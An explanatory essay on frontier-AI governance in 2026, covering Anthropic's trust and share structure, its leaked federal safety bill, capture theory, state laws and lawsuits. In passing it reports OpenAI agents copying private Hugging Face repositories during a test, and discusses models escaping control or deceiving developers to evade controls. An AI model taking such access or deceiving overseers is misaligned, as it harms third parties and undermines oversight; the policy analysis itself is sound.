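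The indicator in the last column counts talk about extreme risk in a company's favour. Critics of capability framing would object that a company can improve its grade by publishing a frightening essay. The institute would presumably answer that the public can't prepare for a danger nobody mentions, and that this is one indicator among many. The separate scores are still worth checking. The grades are also a year old and predate Anthropic's change of policy, OpenAI's pause and the arrival of the evaluators.

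### Who could overrule the chief executive?

Frameworks and evaluators leave the final decision with management, so it matters whether anyone inside the company's legal structure can reverse it. Anthropic described an unusual arrangement when it filed to go public in October 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by their holding company. They can give away the 80% of their wealth they have pledged without losing that vote, which lapses only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

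Public shareholders therefore can't overrule Amodei, who is one of the seven. This protects him from being voted out whether he is reckless or makes a cautious, expensive decision, such as delaying a model that investors would rather sell.

The trust is the only outside check, and it works indirectly, through the directors it chooses. Those directors could dismiss a chief executive or order him to hold back a model. The trustees themselves don't approve training runs, and they depend on others to tell them when something is wrong. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend the terms, so the strength of that power depends on how hard the terms are to change and who has to agree.

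OpenAI's history shows why such powers may be unreliable. Its board had the legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days because staff and investors took his side. OpenAI has since agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee of its board can halt a release. Other labs have weaker formal checks. Zuckerberg alone controls most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control most of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent.

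Anthropic could strengthen the checks provided by METR and its own trustees by connecting them. METR's staff can see what happens in the company's training runs but can't stop them. The power to replace directors belongs to the trustees, who don't watch the training. If the evaluators sent unredacted findings straight to the trustees, and Anthropic needed the trustees' consent to remove an evaluator, management could no longer end the scrutiny on its own.

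## Would the laws that AI companies ask for bind their own conduct?

METR can publish findings that embarrass Anthropic, but Anthropic can stop working with METR. Only a law could require a lab to keep its evaluators, or let someone outside the company block a release that the chief executive wants. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for legislation, but some critics expect any law the labs help write to require little of them.

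### What regulatory capture predicts

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its best-known form in 1971, when he argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want. Unlike a voter with a few dollars at stake, a company with billions at stake will pay people to read a draft bill.

In *The AI distraction machine* (2026), Geoff Mulgan, a professor at University College London who was once Tony Blair's head of policy, applies a version of this to AI. He argues that AI executives have to say their technology will transform the world in order to raise capital, but that if it will, private companies are hardly the right ones to guide it. Mulgan lists seven moves they use to escape this contradiction, two of which concern legislation. In one, which he calls the "feint", leaders call for regulation in public and lobby against it in private, or propose radical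 ideas such as a universal basic income because they are confident that nobody will adopt them. In the other, they block any institution that could challenge them, while supporting committees, summits and expert panels.

In *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, Atal Ahmadzai (2026) compares talk of AI "going rogue" with the old legal fiction that a corporation is a person, which he thinks helped the East India Company plunder without restraint. He argues that if people see a model as an independent agent, they blame it for failures that are the responsibility of the people who set its goals and designed its tests. He expects the resulting panic to produce rules that protect the companies' power rather than the public.

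Neither man tests his argument against the text of a bill. Mulgan's figures include about 3,500 lobbyists working on AI in Washington and a federal lobbying budget of more than $40 million in the first half of 2026. These figures indicate the scale of the industry's lobbying but don't show what it is lobbying for.

The theory can also be hard to disprove. A critic can call a weak law capture because it protects a lab from the government, or a strict law capture because it protects the lab from smaller competitors. A fair test needs predictions that could prove false. If Mulgan and Ahmadzai are right, we would expect the labs to favour rules about models and rules that hamper their rivals, and to resist liability, state laws and any outside power to stop them.

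### The leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson confirmed that it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic had published that framework in June, alongside an essay by Amodei. The essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aeroplanes. Readers can therefore compare the draft with what Anthropic had said it wanted.

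| | What Anthropic had called for | What the draft contained |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty? | Training a model with compute above a threshold | A threshold of 10^25 calculations in training, and a revenue test of $500 million |
| Who evaluates? | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators who register with the Commerce Department, certify themselves and may take payment from the lab |
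| What must the government prove to block a model? | That it presents unacceptable risks, in light of an outside assessment | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| Which state laws fall? | Few, and only in exchange for a very strong federal standard | Laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI |

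The thresholds in the first row come from *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). They don't fit the prediction about rivals very well. If a company has to meet both tests, as it does for the main duties in California's law, most start-ups would be exempt. A lab that wanted to burden small competitors with paperwork would have left out the revenue test.

The evaluators are a much bigger problem. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the draft set no standards for them and did not let the Commerce Department set any. The main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, includes both standards and licensing. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer "the least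 bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft forbade payments that depend on the result, but an evaluator who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, as Enron's auditor did.

The department would have to petition a federal court to block a model and make its own case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and any order would last 45 days. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

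The word "imminent" could exclude some very large risks. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that a model will help somebody kill a million people in the coming year. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, but a judge could reasonably find that a 1% risk spread over a year is not imminent. A model that was about to injure 51 people would easily meet the test.

The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have met that standard. OpenAI's agents copied four private code repositories, which is far less than $1 billion in damage, and the attack had been over for about a week when OpenAI connected it with its own test. The department would have had to persuade a judge that a far worse attack was about to happen.

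The draft also required the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", noticed that it did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. American judges normally weigh the public interest when they decide whether to issue an injunction, so they might consider that harm anyway, but the developer's lawyers would point out which harms Congress had listed.

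*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the draft, no other federal agency or official could have suspended a model. Hashim adds that the draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending one on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

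The draft would also have pre-empted, or overridden with federal law, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Amodei had written in June that Anthropic helped to pass all three. The FRONTIER Act would override them too, though Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the version circulated in June would do so for only three years. Both bills exempt state laws on child safety.

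Hashim credits Anthropic with good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research, where he thinks its draft improved on FRONTIER. But the journalist Brian Merchant (2026) called the whole thing "a bad joke" in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*.

### "Not precise enough"

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces his statement and argues with it line by line. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to know what the company's framework would look like as a bill. He said the draft left out Amodei's ideas about pacing partly because they were so new.

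He called the pre-emption language "not precise enough" and promised to revise it so that states could keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also gave a political reason for including pre-emption at all: some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. That is true, and FRONTIER's sponsors evidently reasoned the same way.

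Cimino defended the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds by saying they came directly from California law. But that law, SB 53, uses them to define the risks that a company must assess and disclose, while Anthropic's draft used them to define the danger that the government must prove before it can act. A company can fairly easily write a report about a remote risk, but a government lawyer may find it impossible to prove that the same risk is imminent.

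Cimino compared the courts' role in blocking to their role in urgent cases of workplace danger. Mowshowitz replied that under workplace safety law a judge can order a temporary halt without first notifying the employer. He thinks judges should likewise halt a dangerous model first and hear arguments afterwards, because nobody can undo a permanent loss of control.

Anthropic has reason to fear a government with that power. It has clashed with the Department of War, and Mowshowitz himself says that officials dealt with one of its models, Claude Fable 5, in a "terrible ad hoc fashion". Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. But the draft did much more to protect labs from a reckless government than to protect the public from a reckless lab. A law could address Anthropic's fear and still allow a quick halt. For example, it could let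 the government stop a model for a few days, then require it to prove its case at a hearing before extending the halt.

On December 7 Amodei gave a different account of the draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read the draft. He said his team had gone beyond its task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document, and that the pre-emption language was too broad. He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would now join the lobbying in person.

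The head of a large company could plausibly not have read a draft his lobbyists were circulating, but the admission is striking from someone who has made legislation central to his public message. In October his spokesperson described the contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". His statement leaves open who decided to send the text to Congress, and the flaws EconoTimes lists don't include the self-certifying evaluators or the burden on the government in court.

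In his November essay, Amodei had outlined a law with five elements. Labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast a lab could use AI to build better AI, so that recursive self-improvement never became complete, and it would control the pace of frontier development as a whole. The last three elements would govern a lab's internal work. If Congress made embedded evaluators compulsory, Anthropic could no longer end METR's access on its own, so this outline would bind the company far more than the leaked draft would.

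A legal speed limit also resembles a cartel, because it stops every company from improving its product too quickly and may keep the leaders in front. It would have a drawback for a leader too, since a rival that is behind can use the wait to catch up. But an outline is not much of a commitment, and the next text that Anthropic sends to Congress will be better evidence of what it wants.

### Liability and elections

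The labs disagree about liability, which capture theory doesn't predict. In 2024 Anthropic sent a letter asking for changes to SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom later vetoed. According to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, Anthropic wanted the bill to focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" instead of enforcing precautions before any harm had occurred.

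Anthropic was therefore asking for liability in place of outside enforcement. Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, so a lab has less to lose than the public does from a large enough accident. If an accident killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would come to $10 trillion, about 76 times the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand this autumn.

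OpenAI's position in Illinois fits the theory much better. In April 2026 Wired reported that the company supported a bill, SB 3444, that would shield labs from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in property damage. A lab would qualify if it had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill.

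Altman's statements on regulation also look much like Mulgan's feint. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. The next month Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep its general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's high-risk category. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind, and OpenAI has since become friendlier to state lawmakers under pressure from its own staff, but his first testimony was not a reliable guide to the regulation he would later support.

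In August 2026 dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published a letter about AI-driven cyberattacks, urging governments to "fund cyber defense" and give hospitals and water utilities access to defensive AI. JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen replied that such a serious threat also justified "binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability" for the companies creating it (Common Dreams, *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*). He was right about that letter, since some signatories would presumably sell the defences. But he was less fair to Anthropic, which had called for binding tests two months earlier.

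Money linked to the two companies has gone to opposite sides in elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns), started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found it. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that the super PAC had spent $28.4 million by mid-October, including $8.2 million to defeat Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

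Bores lost his race for Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Brockman, who had given his own money and not OpenAI's, withdrew a further $25 million after the company's employees objected. Still, legislators who saw what happened to Bores could reasonably conclude that writing a law OpenAI's president disliked was risky.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, which supports candidates who want AI safety rules. In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a fund backing Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 53. The same week, Politico published Anthropic's draft, which would have overridden SB 53. The donations and the draft look more like the work of different teams than a single corporate strategy, whether cynical or sincere.

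### What the state laws require

The three state laws that the draft would have overridden all apply to large developers and regulate their behaviour more directly than the draft did. The details for New York and Illinois come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
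| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect certain whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, and an independent audit every year from 2028 |

A lab can break SB 53 even if its model does nothing wrong. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. If a lab promises in its framework to monitor every hacking test and its managers leave some unmonitored, California's attorney general can sue. Such a suit would be a form of the accountability De and colleagues found missing from the labs' own documents.

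The main weakness of SB 53 is that the company writes its own promises. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The endorsement therefore committed Anthropic to little that was new, but it still has some value, because a company can drop a voluntary practice whenever it becomes inconvenient. Under SB 53, a company can still rewrite its framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

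The penalties are also small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's limit for a first violation is also $1 million, down from $10 million in the version its legislature originally passed.

The Hugging Face attack alarmed the industry more than any other event this year, but it might not even have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53, so OpenAI may have had no clear duty to report it to California. The law's definition covers catastrophes, and deaths or injuries that result from a loss of control or the theft of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed that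 its agents had deceived anyone.

Industry pressure helps explain some of these gaps. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from July 2025, Wiener presented the bill as a transparency measure that built on the "trust, but verify" approach of the governor's experts. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology companies then lobbied to weaken the bill, and that it lost safety and liability provisions along the way. His later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, describes late amendments that narrowed the group of employees the law protects. The final text covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify, although he would be well placed to see how fast a company was moving.

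Illinois's audits are the most promising of these duties because they don't rely on the company's own account. Under Anthropic's draft, federal evaluators who certified themselves could have replaced the audits before the first one took place.

### Laws that already exist

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, argued that the government already had most of the powers it needed. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," she said in 2023. In a New York Times essay that May, she wrote that the commission could use its existing authority against AI companies that colluded, defrauded people or competed unfairly. The commission can also stop a practice that substantially harms consumers, if they can't reasonably avoid the harm and the benefits don't outweigh it.

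In December 2023, for example, the commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Rite Aid had used it to look for shoplifters, and staff wrongly accused customers because of false matches. The commission objected that the company had not tested the system's accuracy, trained its employees properly or checked how often the matches were wrong. These were all failures of conduct, and the commission didn't need to establish how powerful the software was.

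Khan's argument is strong for harms like these. It is weaker for extreme risk, because the commission usually acts after people have complained, generally can't fine a company for a first offence, and changes its priorities with each president. Federal hacking law requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could sue for negligence but could recover only its own losses, which were small compared with the danger the attack revealed.

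Product liability law may do more to expose decisions inside a lab. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company had squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch its model before a Google event. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Raine had misused the product. Whatever a court decides, in a case like this the family's lawyers can demand internal messages and question managers under oath about the launch date, which METR and Apollo cannot do.

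State attorneys general can also sue on behalf of the public. In October 2026 eight of them sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. Hashim and Irwin report that the attorneys general modelled their case on New Mexico's consumer-protection suit against Meta, in which a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March 2026. Anthropic's draft would not have affected such cases, because it left child-safety laws in place.

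A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on November 12 goes much further. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, which allow a court to order a company to stop. The nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property themselves, a condition that California's voters imposed on private plaintiffs in 2004. The state's highest court has since accepted that an organisation can meet this condition by spending its own resources to counter the practice. But a judge may well hesitate to halt an entire industry under a general law about unfairness.

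The nonprofits support their case with the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Defendants in negligence cases often argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. An executive who has said publicly that his product might kill everyone can't easily argue that, and a jury may wonder why he kept building it. If the labs meant the warnings only to protect themselves from blame, their lawyers would surely have advised against them.

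A warning can still protect a company if the law makes it a defence. In 1992 the US Supreme Court held that a federal law requiring warnings on cigarette packets blocked some state-law claims by smokers that tobacco companies had failed to warn them. A federal AI law that required frightening disclosures and overrode state liability law would give the labs a similar defence. According to Cimino, Anthropic's draft preserved the states' common law on liability, so the company's warnings could still have been used against it in court.
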